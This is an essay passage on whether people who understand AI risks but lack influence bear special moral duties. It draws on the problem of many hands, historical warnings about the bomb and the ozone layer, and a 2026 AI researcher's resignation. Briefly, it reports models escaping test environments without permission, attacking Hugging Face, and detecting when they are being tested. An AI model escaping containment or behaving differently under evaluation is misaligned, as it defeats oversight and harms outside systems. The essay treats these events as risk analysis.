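# Moral responsibility of people who understand AI risks but have little influence over them

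## Whose responsibility is in question, and for what?

A small number of companies, called frontier AI companies, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many more people understand some of the dangers but have little influence over them. Some of these people work at frontier AI companies, while others study AI at universities or have read a great deal about it. The moral question is whether knowing about a danger gives them duties that other people do not have, and what those duties could require when one person can change so little.

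### The dangers, and how they spread

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, sorts the risks into three groups. People can misuse AI systems, for example for fraud, cyberattacks or help with making biological weapons. Systems can also malfunction, and the most serious malfunction is loss of control, in which a system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Finally, widespread use can harm society, for example by destroying jobs or weakening people's ability to think for themselves.

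Experts disagree about how big these dangers are. Some consider a catastrophic loss of control implausible, because they expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. Economists also disagree about how AI will affect jobs, partly because they make different assumptions about whether it will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. So understanding the risks can't mean knowing that a disaster is coming, and two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and 40% may understand the evidence equally well.

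Once built, AI systems spread through release, copying and adoption. A company that releases a model can keep it on its own machines and let customers use it remotely, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards from them more easily. Copying can happen even if the weights are not published. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Adoption happens when firms, hospitals, schools and individuals start using the systems.

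Before a model is released, most of the people who could hold it back work for one company. By the time people are adopting it, nearly everyone could help hold it back, but each person has very little influence.

### Three people

Three fictional people will serve as examples.

The engineer works at a frontier AI company on post-training, the stage when developers refine a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. She is an insider, meaning someone who works or recently worked at a company that builds AI systems. She has seen how the company's models did on unpublished tests, and she uses internal models stronger than any on sale. Bengio and colleagues list this sort of information, along with safety problems that arise during development, among the things that developers know and outsiders often do not. Her knowledge is still partial, because other teams choose the training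 data and she hears about the executives' plans when everybody else in the company does.

An engineer can do her own work well or badly, raise a worry with her manager, refuse a task, or quit. She can't decide whether a model is released, and she has no influence over rival companies. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) describes engineers in a similar position, who may have limited influence in their organisations and may expect managers, liability officers or social responsibility staff to weigh the wider harms. These limits are separate, because an engineer who assumes that weighing those harms is someone else's job might have more influence than she uses.

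The academic studies how AI systems fail. He is an outsider, someone who understands the risks but does not work at a frontier company. He probably knows the research literature better than the engineer does, and he can experiment on models whose weights are public. He can't see the companies' unpublished tests, and he can't check their work by building a leading model himself, since that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. He can publish, teach, advise a government and talk to journalists, but no company has to listen to him. He is still connected to the industry, because some of his students will go to work at frontier companies and some of his findings will help those companies build stronger systems.

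The citizen works outside computing. She has read the public reports, the companies' safety documents, and the critics of both. She can follow the arguments but can't check most of the technical claims, so much of what she knows depends on her judgment about whom to trust. She has no effect on any technical decision, but she can vote, write to her representative, give money, join a campaign, and choose which AI products to use.

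Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical Risk for AI*, distinguish the people who make decisions about a risk from the people who bear it, and point out that anyone without a say in such decisions depends on those who have one. All three of our people depend on others for the largest decisions, such as whether to build the next system and when to release it. The engineer's case is awkward, though, because she also helps carry out those decisions.

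### What "responsible" can mean

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two uses of the question "what is a person responsible for?" It can be about who was at fault for something, such as an accident, or about someone's duties, such as a parent's duty to care for a child or an employee's duty to do a job. Backward-looking responsibility is being open to blame or praise for something that has happened, and forward-looking responsibility is being the one who ought to see to something from now on. A safety officer hired the week after an accident has many forward-looking responsibilities but no backward-looking responsibility for the accident.

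The worst outcomes that people fear from AI lie in the future, so most of the questions about our three people are about what they are responsible for doing now. But a person who neglects those responsibilities may later deserve blame for the result.

Causal responsibility is a thinner notion that doesn't require a moral agent. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a storm, which can be causally responsible for damage to a house without being to blame for it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) suggest that something is a cause, though not necessarily the main one, if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. Suppose three people push a car over a cliff when any two of them could have done it. No single push was necessary, but each was a necessary part of a pair that would have been enough,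 so each was a cause. This test is so broad that a great many people help to cause whatever a widely used AI system does, including some who have never heard of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must be causally connected to the outcome, which usually means that she had some control over events. She must also have been able to know and consider what her actions might lead to, and have been free to act otherwise. People who understand AI risks but have little influence over them meet the knowledge condition better than almost anybody, but they have hardly any of the control that the causal condition usually requires.

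Many philosophers assume that people cannot be responsible for what they cannot control. Van de Poel and Sand first ask what type of control each type of responsibility requires. None of our three people controls whether AI turns out well for humanity. Each controls smaller things, such as what she says when a colleague or neighbour asks whether the danger is real. It would be unfair to blame the citizen for a catastrophe, but it might still be fair to ask how she used her vote and her spare time.

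Legal responsibility, by contrast, concerns what a court may penalise or make someone pay for. Bengio and colleagues report that nobody is sure how well existing liability law fits general-purpose AI, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, the organisations that deploy the systems, and users. Conduct can also be lawful but morally wrong. For example, an academic who says nothing about a danger he has found will often break no law but may still do wrong.

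The distinction between a duty not to contribute to a harm and a duty to prevent it also matters a good deal for people with little influence. Porter and colleagues say that people have a duty not to harm others actively or without justification and, in some circumstances, a duty to come to their aid. The engineer could stop contributing by resigning, but that would prevent very little. The citizen already contributes almost nothing, so if she has a substantial duty, it is probably to make some effort at prevention. For an engineer who works on safety, the two duties may conflict, because the job that gives her a chance to prevent harm also helps the company build the system.

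The other distinction is between a reason and an obligation. A reason counts in favour of an act. If a person has an obligation to act, she does wrong if she fails to do so without a good excuse, and others may fairly blame her. The citizen has a reason to spend Saturday writing to her representative about AI, but she also has a reason to visit her uncle in hospital, and nobody would say that she wronged anyone by visiting him instead. It is easy to show that a person has some reason to act against AI risk and then assume that she is obliged to.

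### The problem of many hands

Responsibility for an outcome is harder to assign when many people contribute to it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this "the problem of many hands". He argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible.

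A well-known example from computing is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. One operator was used to ignoring the machine's cryptic error messages, because most of them did not concern patient safety. The investigators found it hard to blame any single person, because each person's failing might not have been fatal without the others.

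An AI model passes through even more hands. Suppose that a chatbot gives a man usable instructions for making a poison, and people die. An inquiry could work its way back through the six stages of development that Bengio and colleagues set out:

- *Data collection.* A team removed dangerous chemistry from the training text but missed some documents in a language that none of them reads.
- *Pre-training.* Engineers trained the model on trillions of words, far too many for anyone to look through.
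- *Post-training.* Contractors ranked the model's answers, following guidelines that somebody else had written, and our engineer used the rankings to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It refused reliably in English and less reliably in the other language.
- *System integration.* Another team added a filter for harmful outputs. They set it loosely, since they were counting on the refusals.
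- *Release.* A manager approved the model after it had passed the company's tests, and a second company built the chatbot on top of it.
- *Monitoring.* An analyst had the conversation in a queue with several thousand false alarms.

Everyone on this list can truthfully say something in their own defence. The engineer's refusals passed every test that anyone had asked her to run. The manager relied on the tests, and the second company relied on the manager. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, noticed in the 1990s that the people whose acts come closest to a mishap are often not the people who made the decisions behind it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates that analysis. It adds that developers now build on ready-made models, each already the work of many people, so even more people are involved. But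 it calls tracing responsibility a technical challenge that people can address. In the poison case, decent records of who set the filter and why would help an inquiry considerably.

Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that trained models make the old problem worse. Each model is "a single artifact" that combines the judgment of the people who produced the data, ranked the answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the safety thresholds. In most institutions one person can catch another's mistake, whereas a skewed ranking guideline affects every copy of a model at once. When something goes wrong, people then say that the model "went rogue" and overlook everyone behind it. Singhal holds that only people and institutions can answer for the failure, each according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. That standard seems sensible, but it gives no single verdict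 on someone like our engineer, who has a lot of knowledge, almost no authority and an uncertain ability to intervene.

In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) objects that blaming only the company makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. Thompson would rather hold individuals more accountable, and rejects the excuse that comes most naturally to people in large organisations, that someone else would have done it if they hadn't. If that excuse works for one person, it also works for every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible for anything. This is a good answer to someone who wants to escape blame, but it doesn't show that the engineer's refusal would have reduced the harm. Someone deciding what to do next will also want to know whether it would.

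Thompson also suggests describing the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm" of an oil spill, but particular people did skip the usual precautions when drilling the well. Likewise, no one at an AI company is responsible for AI risk as such, but someone may well be responsible for cutting a month of testing to a week, and our engineer may be responsible for writing "no concerns" on a review form when she had two concerns.

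Even so, Thompson concedes that the damage can exceed the sum of the blame after an inquiry has given every individual a fair share. The proposed remedy is to appoint particular people to oversee how the organisation works and recommend changes, so that everyone knows in advance who must answer. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, and Thompson admits that these requirements conflict. The engineer has inside knowledge but depends on the company for her salary, and the academic, who is independent, can't see the test results.

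Thompson also says that the people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to repair it, while those with the power may not have known, though they usually should have. It is unfair to blame the engineer for not making a repair she had no authority to make. But she could have told the people who had that authority, and if they already knew and did nothing, she could have considered whom else to tell.

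## What have people who saw a danger done, and what came of it?

People in positions much like the engineer's and the academic's have faced these choices before. Two of the cases below come from the project that built the atomic bomb, one from the discovery that spray cans were harming the ozone layer, and one from a frontier AI company in September 2026.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was working in Liverpool when the Second World War began. In early 1944 he went to Los Alamos, New Mexico, with a group of British scientists to join the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb. He disliked the idea of the bomb but thought that if Germany built one, only the threat of an Allied bomb would stop Hitler from using it.

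In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat described how that argument failed. Over dinner one evening in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Rotblat was recalling this four decades later, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had seen Russia as the enemy within weeks of taking charge. Towards the end of 1944, Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to go home.

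He could do little else, because he was one of a couple of dozen British visitors on a project that employed more than 100,000 people, and he had no say in how anyone would use the bomb. Even leaving was unpleasant, because the laboratory's intelligence officers had a thick file of allegations that he was a Soviet spy. He could refute most of them, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was going. He gave them another true reason instead, that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, and a box with all his papers vanished from the train to New York.

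The project went on without him. The army tested a bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later. His departure could hardly have persuaded anyone to follow him, because almost nobody knew why he left.

Any influence Rotblat had came later. He moved into medical physics and began to campaign against nuclear weapons. In 1957 he helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk in private. Participants credit these meetings with helping to make possible the test ban treaty of 1963 and later arms control treaties. It is hard to know how much the meetings contributed, since governments had their own reasons to sign. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, half a century after he left Los Alamos. Leaving probably gave him some moral authority as a campaigner, but he also had to campaign for decades.

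### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

The scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had finished most of their work by the spring of 1945 and had time to think about what would happen next. One of them, the German refugee James Franck, had joined on the condition that he could put his views to senior officials if America was about to get a bomb before anyone else. He now chaired a committee of seven, which finished its report on 11 June.

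Franck's committee argued that America could not keep its lead in nuclear weapons for more than a few years. It therefore expected a surprise attack on Japan to start an arms race and destroy the trust that any later agreement on control would need. The committee proposed that America first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

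Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work, left it at Stimson's office with a covering note pointing out that the report did not mention the lives that using the bomb might save. A few days later a panel of four senior scientists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Historians are not sure whether Stimson ever read Franck's report.

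Leo Szilard, a member of the committee, then tried to reach the President. The physicist had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction and had helped start the American programme. In July he wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless America had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues in Chicago signed the final version with him. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer opposed circulating it.

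Many of the signatories' colleagues shared their concern, though they did not all want the same thing. On 12 July the laboratory's managers polled 150 of its scientists. Only 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective. The largest group, 46%, wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. Another 26% preferred a demonstration in America with Japanese observers.

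Szilard sent the petition through official channels, so it had to go through Groves. Groves distrusted Szilard and had already ordered agents to follow him. He held on to the petition until 1 August, when Truman was still abroad, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. When Szilard tried to publish it after the war, the army classified it, and it stayed secret for more than a decade.

The committee was right about the arms race, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. But a demonstration might not have prevented the race, because Stalin already had a bomb programme and spies at Los Alamos.

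The same scientists had much more success after the war. In late 1945 and 1946 they lobbied against a bill that would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy, and Congress passed a different law that put a civilian commission in charge. The scientists probably deserve a good part of the credit. They were no more expert than they had been the previous summer, but they could now talk to newspapers and members of Congress, and Groves could no longer hold back their letters.

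### Rowland, Molina and the ozone layer

In 1973 Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and Mario Molina, who had just finished his doctorate, wondered what happened to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) after they were released. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans and refrigerators because they react with almost nothing. Rowland and Molina realised that this also meant nothing in the lower atmosphere would remove them. The gases would drift into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine.

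A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, and a second reaction then frees the chlorine to do it again, so one chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. Because ozone shields living things from ultraviolet light, a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer and crop damage. Rowland told his wife that the work was going well but that it looked like the end of the world.

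Neither chemist had any power over the industry, but anyone with the right training could check their work. They published it in *Nature* in June 1974, and in September they called a press conference and said governments should ban CFCs in spray cans. Many chemists thought scientists should not get involved in such matters. A trade magazine for the spray can industry suggested the critics might be working for Soviet intelligence, and for about a decade few chemistry departments invited Rowland to lecture.

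The first results came quickly. Some Americans stopped buying spray cans, one large manufacturer dropped CFCs in 1975, and the National Academy of Sciences broadly confirmed the theory in 1976. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and a few other countries did the same.

Progress then stalled as manufacturers found more uses for CFCs in refrigeration, foam and electronics cleaning, and world production rose again in the 1980s. The Academy's estimates of the eventual ozone loss rose from 7% in 1976 to more than 16% in 1979, then fell to between 2% and 4% in 1984. Someone following the subject closely in 1984 could reasonably have concluded that Rowland had exaggerated.

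In May 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that more than a third of the ozone over its Antarctic station disappeared each spring. No model had predicted this. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, publicly supported international limits in 1986, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a complete phase-out. Rowland and Molina shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1995.

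Of the four cases, this one gives the most hope that a warning can work, but the two chemists had a lot of help. The ozone hole alarmed the public, and chemical companies knew they could develop substitutes. American producers already faced rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face them too. Other scientists were studying chlorine in the stratosphere in 1974, so someone else would probably have made the connection within a few years. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, so getting the warning a few years sooner mattered a great deal.

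### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

By 2026 it was no longer unusual for AI researchers to resign in public. Two did so within days of each other that February. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at the AI company Anthropic, warned in a public letter that "the world is in peril". CNN reported that Sharma did not say why he was leaving and referred to the company only vaguely. Anthropic thanked Sharma for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI, was far more specific. In a *New York Times* essay, Hitzig objected to the company's advertising plans because people had told its chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and the company might use this information to manipulate them.

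Jacob Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. He worked on making models more capable, though some reports call him a safety researcher. He announced his resignation on X just after 8 p.m. New York time on Tuesday 8 September, according to the time encoded in the post's identifying number. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also date the post to Tuesday, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, dates it to Monday the 7th.

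He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private, and he urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

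Coxon mostly disclosed what the people building AI believe, rather than a hidden accident or a broken rule. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners and models could now detect when someone was testing them. These beliefs are useful to know, but an outsider can't check them the way a chemist could check Rowland and Molina's findings.

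Coxon lost his Anthropic shares by resigning. He told Mills that employees own none of their equity until they have stayed for six months, and he left after four. The shares may have been worth a lot, since Nolan reports that Anthropic was hoping for a stock market valuation of up to $2 trillion, but nobody has published the sum. He kept his equity in OpenAI. Giving up the money is decent evidence that he wasn't trying to inflate Anthropic's value, which is how sceptics often explain such warnings, but it isn't evidence that he was right about the danger.

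Two senior colleagues who had not resigned backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that researchers only had methods that "nudge" models towards better behaviour. Their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee who had been there for four months, and showed that people could say these things without resigning.

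The post had more than 115 million views in under a day. Huamani describes this as reaching more than 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the total with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar message, and about 1 million in two days for Sharma.

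### The political response

Politicians reacted almost at once. According to Lichtenberg, Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours, and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and said that "the very people building this technology" admitted the threat.

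In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) counted dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, who called for urgent action. Their proposals included a compulsory off switch for AI systems and a special committee on AI. But the Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no sign of hurry, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. Many Democrats spoke of dealing with AI in 2027. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

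Coxon went on to appear on ABC's Sunday politics programme on 13 September. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he was due to testify on 5 October, alongside representatives of AI companies, to the City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills.

President Trump at first largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering (Hallas, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, 14 September 2026). He softened somewhat during the autumn. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026), and in early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed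 "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

### How much of this did Coxon cause?

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation post with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same legislation, which a decade of hearings had not done. The senators did come together after the post, but a lot of other things had happened shortly before it.

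In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems without permission. In one case the models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support tools for slowing AI development, and by September Nolan put the number of signatories at more than 1,300. In the days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's leaders said AI was entering a dangerous phase. On the day of the post, the company announced that one of its models had made a breakthrough in mathematics.

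Lichtenberg thinks anger about data centres mattered too. Public opinion had turned against them in February and March, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of Americans thought it was a bad idea to build them quickly, and 77% were worried about their electricity bills. A politician seen standing up to AI companies could please more voters than in 2024.

Polls give some idea of how much public opinion moved. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of 1,277 adults in a survey that ended on 20 September said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier. The poll's margin of error was three points. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin for the change is around four points, so the "new high" could easily be noise.

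Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, suggests that public opinion did not shift much after the test escapes and Coxon's post. It found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since the March survey, which came before both events. It also found that 73% were worried that AI could threaten human survival, but that question has no earlier result for comparison. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025, eleven months before Coxon resigned, in which 53% already thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity.

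Coxon had some smaller effects. Sanders used the insiders' admissions to argue for his bill, the speaker of New York's council asked for Coxon by name, and Hubinger and Marks replied to him directly. He probably made a political argument that was already coming happen sooner, and gave politicians somebody to quote. There is little evidence that he changed many voters' minds, and nobody yet knows whether he changed a law.

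The size of his audience was also partly luck. Lichtenberg draws on the work of Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, who described how a claim, true or false, can spread because each person who repeats it makes it seem more plausible to the next, whatever the evidence. Small differences, such as which accounts share a post in the first hour, can start this process. If so, Coxon's post didn't have to be a hundred times better than Sharma's letter to reach a much larger audience, and the next researcher to resign shouldn't expect a hundred million views.

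### The warnings that nobody remembers

All four of these cases are famous, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Suppose 1,000 people give sound warnings about various dangers. The people in charge publicly act on 20 of them. They ignore another 100, which the press finds out about after something has gone wrong. The other 880 leave no public trace. A historian working from newspapers will find 120 warnings, of which 20 succeeded, and will conclude that about one in six works, when the true figure might be one in fifty.

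The share of warnings that worked might also be higher than one in six. Some of the 880 could have prevented an accident, for example when an engineer told her manager about a problem and the manager delayed the release, which left nothing to report. If that happened 200 times, 22% of the warnings worked. So the record could make warnings look either more or less effective than they are. It almost certainly makes the people who give them look more reliable than they are, because someone who predicts a disaster that never comes is easy to forget.

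The record could easily have been different. Rotblat kept his reasons for leaving from his colleagues, and if he had gone on to a quiet career in a hospital, few people would know his name. Lise Meitner, one of the physicists who first explained nuclear fission, refused an invitation to join the British team that went to Los Alamos. Her refusal rarely appears in lists of protests, perhaps because refusing to join is less dramatic than leaving. In the week Sharma and Hitzig left, CNN counted at least seven departures from xAI, another frontier company, including two of its founders. Some of those who left may have been worried about safety, but in most cases nobody outside the company knows.

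### What researchers have measured

Measuring people's opinions before and after they hear a warning is a better way to find out whether it works. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did this at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, spoke for 13 minutes about why AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then put questions and objections to him for about 35 minutes before the audience had its turn. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

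Of about 180 people there, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 54 giving the same answer both times, 29 raising their estimate and 6 lowering it. Estimates changed most among those who had heard only a little about the subject, by 12 percentage points on average. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

That's a modest effect, and the study may well overstate it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they started out far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. No comparison group heard a different talk. Some people may have raised their answers because they could tell what the speaker hoped for. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, so the results leave out any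 of them who were unconvinced. Soares was also one of the study's two authors. The second survey took place the same evening, so nobody knows how many people still felt the same a month later or did anything about it.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people to see which might move them to act. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while warnings about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers also looked at internet searches after the best-known expert warnings of 2023, such as the statement by hundreds of researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported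 on suicides that families linked to chatbots.

These researchers want the public to press for regulation, so they had no obvious motive to make expert warnings look weak. But searches are a crude measure of influence, since a warning could persuade twenty legislators and hardly affect how many people search. Ten months after they published, Coxon wrote about extinction and drew a bigger audience than any of the earlier warnings. That doesn't refute them, because reading a post takes less effort than joining a campaign, and by then a summer of real incidents had made the danger easier to picture.

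Trippenbach and colleagues are more hopeful about organised pressure. They cite a study by Matt Grossmann, who found nearly 300 interest groups that historians credit with specific changes in American policy since 1945. Historians write more about laws that passed than about campaigns that failed, so this count, like the famous cases, is skewed towards successes, and it doesn't show how many groups tried. Still, it suggests that outsiders credited with changing a law have often worked together. The Chicago scientists followed that pattern in 1946, as did Rotblat from 1957.

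## Does knowing about a danger create special duties?

When Sherwood Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans, many chemists thought he had overstepped his role. They believed a chemist's job was to get the chemistry right, and that society as a whole should decide what to do about it. The engineer and the academic could make the same argument about AI.

### Bridgman, Popper and the bomb

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, denied that scientists owe society more than other people do. *Prof Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945) reports that he placed responsibility for the weapon on "the government and people who called for its creation". His main reason, given in a 1947 essay, was that understanding nature takes everything a person has, so a scientist can't accept limits on tools or subjects. He thought having to answer for whatever others do with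 a discovery would be a serious limit. He told *Time* in 1948 that if anybody should feel guilty, it was God, who "put the facts there".

*Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (Jalloh, 2024) shows that Bridgman's own conduct was more complicated. During the war he measured how uranium and plutonium behave under great pressure, work of a kind that helped design bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. In 1946 he wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe, fearing that nobody had properly ruled out that a planned nuclear test would blow up the ocean. His greatest worry was that the public would later learn of the gamble and turn against science. An exploding ocean, he pointed out, "would not very much affect a world of dead men". Jalloh concludes that Bridgman objected to society imposing responsibility on scientists, but not to scientists taking it on freely.

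In a 1950 passage quoted by Today in Science History, Bridgman also conceded that scientists can appreciate some aspects of the relation between science and society better than anyone else, and that if they don't insist on these, nobody will. That sounds a lot like a reason for them to speak up.

In *The moral responsibility of the scientist*, a lecture first given in 1968, the philosopher Karl Popper (1971) turned this kind of reason into a duty. He held that knowledge creates obligations, and that scientists should try to foresee the unintended results of their work and draw attention early to the ones worth avoiding. He also wanted them to remember how little they know, a point that Ackermann (2024) stresses in *The cultural struggle for interpretive sovereignty*. Doing both is hard because a scientist who takes her own fallibility seriously will often be unsure whether there is anything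 to warn about.

The mathematician Jacob Bronowski worried that scientists would claim too much authority. In *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist* (1956), he argued that people who tell scientists "you should not have invented this" are asking them to make decisions that belong to the nation. His example of a scientist who made such a decision alone was Klaus Fuchs, who passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. But Bronowski did not object to a scientist informing an elected leader, who could then decide. His argument is therefore consistent with Popper's duty to warn, since a warning leaves the decision to others.

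Bridgman's position was easier to hold when discoveries took decades to reach the public. Times Higher Education's *Beware the diabolical in the sublime* points out that the same people now often make a discovery and apply it soon afterwards. In AI, the gap can be a few weeks, and the engineer's work goes straight into a product.

### Why a scientist's job is no excuse

The philosopher Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, gives a careful reply to Bridgman. She starts from two duties that everybody has, to avoid being reckless and to avoid being negligent. A person is reckless if she knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, and negligent if she creates one without realising it when she should have realised. If a farmer burns the brush off a field during a dry summer and the fire burns down his neighbour's barn, he is to blame whether he knew the fire could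 spread and didn't care (recklessness) or never thought about it (negligence).

Douglas then asks whether a job can cancel these duties. Most roles, such as parenthood, only add duties, but a few remove some. For example, a defence lawyer who learns about a client's past crime doesn't have to report it, though other people should. The lawyer is exempt only because the justice system gives somebody else the job of uncovering crimes.

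Scientists could claim an exemption from looking out for the dangers of their work if knowledge mattered more than everything else, or if somebody else was looking out for those dangers. Knowledge doesn't matter that much, because nobody would hand over children for chemical experiments, however much scientists could learn. Outsiders can't catch every danger, because scientists make many important choices during the research itself, such as how to classify an odd result. Before the first atomic test, Bethe worked out that the explosion couldn't start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. It is hard to see who outside the project could have done this.

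Society could appoint people to consider the possible harms of research on scientists' behalf. These people would have to follow every project closely and have the power to change it at any point, so scientists would lose the freedom that Bridgman cared about. Douglas concludes that scientists must either accept the ordinary duties themselves or give up most of their independence. A scientist's duty is the same kind of duty as a driver's duty to take care, but a scientist can do much more harm and is nearly always in an unfamiliar situation.

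Jalloh defends a version of Bridgman's view, in which only the values of science should count when scientists investigate and judge theories. That is a good rule for weighing evidence, since an academic shouldn't distort a result because he is afraid of AI. But Douglas is mostly asking what scientists may do to other people, and a scientist who follows Jalloh's rule in the laboratory still has to decide whether to run a dangerous experiment.

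The engineer might have something like the lawyer's exemption, because her company employs other people to look for dangers, but she can rely on them only if they are able to do it well. She can leave a good deal to a safety team that sees all the test results and can delay a release, but not to one that has two days to review them and no veto.

Douglas's argument covers only risks that a person creates. It applies to the engineer, and to the academic when his experiments might help someone build a more dangerous system. If the citizen has a special duty, it must have a different basis.

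### What the duty could rest on

Suppose a passenger collapses on a flight, and a doctor three rows back recognises a heart attack. She didn't cause it, she isn't on duty, and she has no equipment. She should still tell the crew to land, because she can see what is wrong and they can't. Her duty comes from her ability to help, which is mostly her knowledge.

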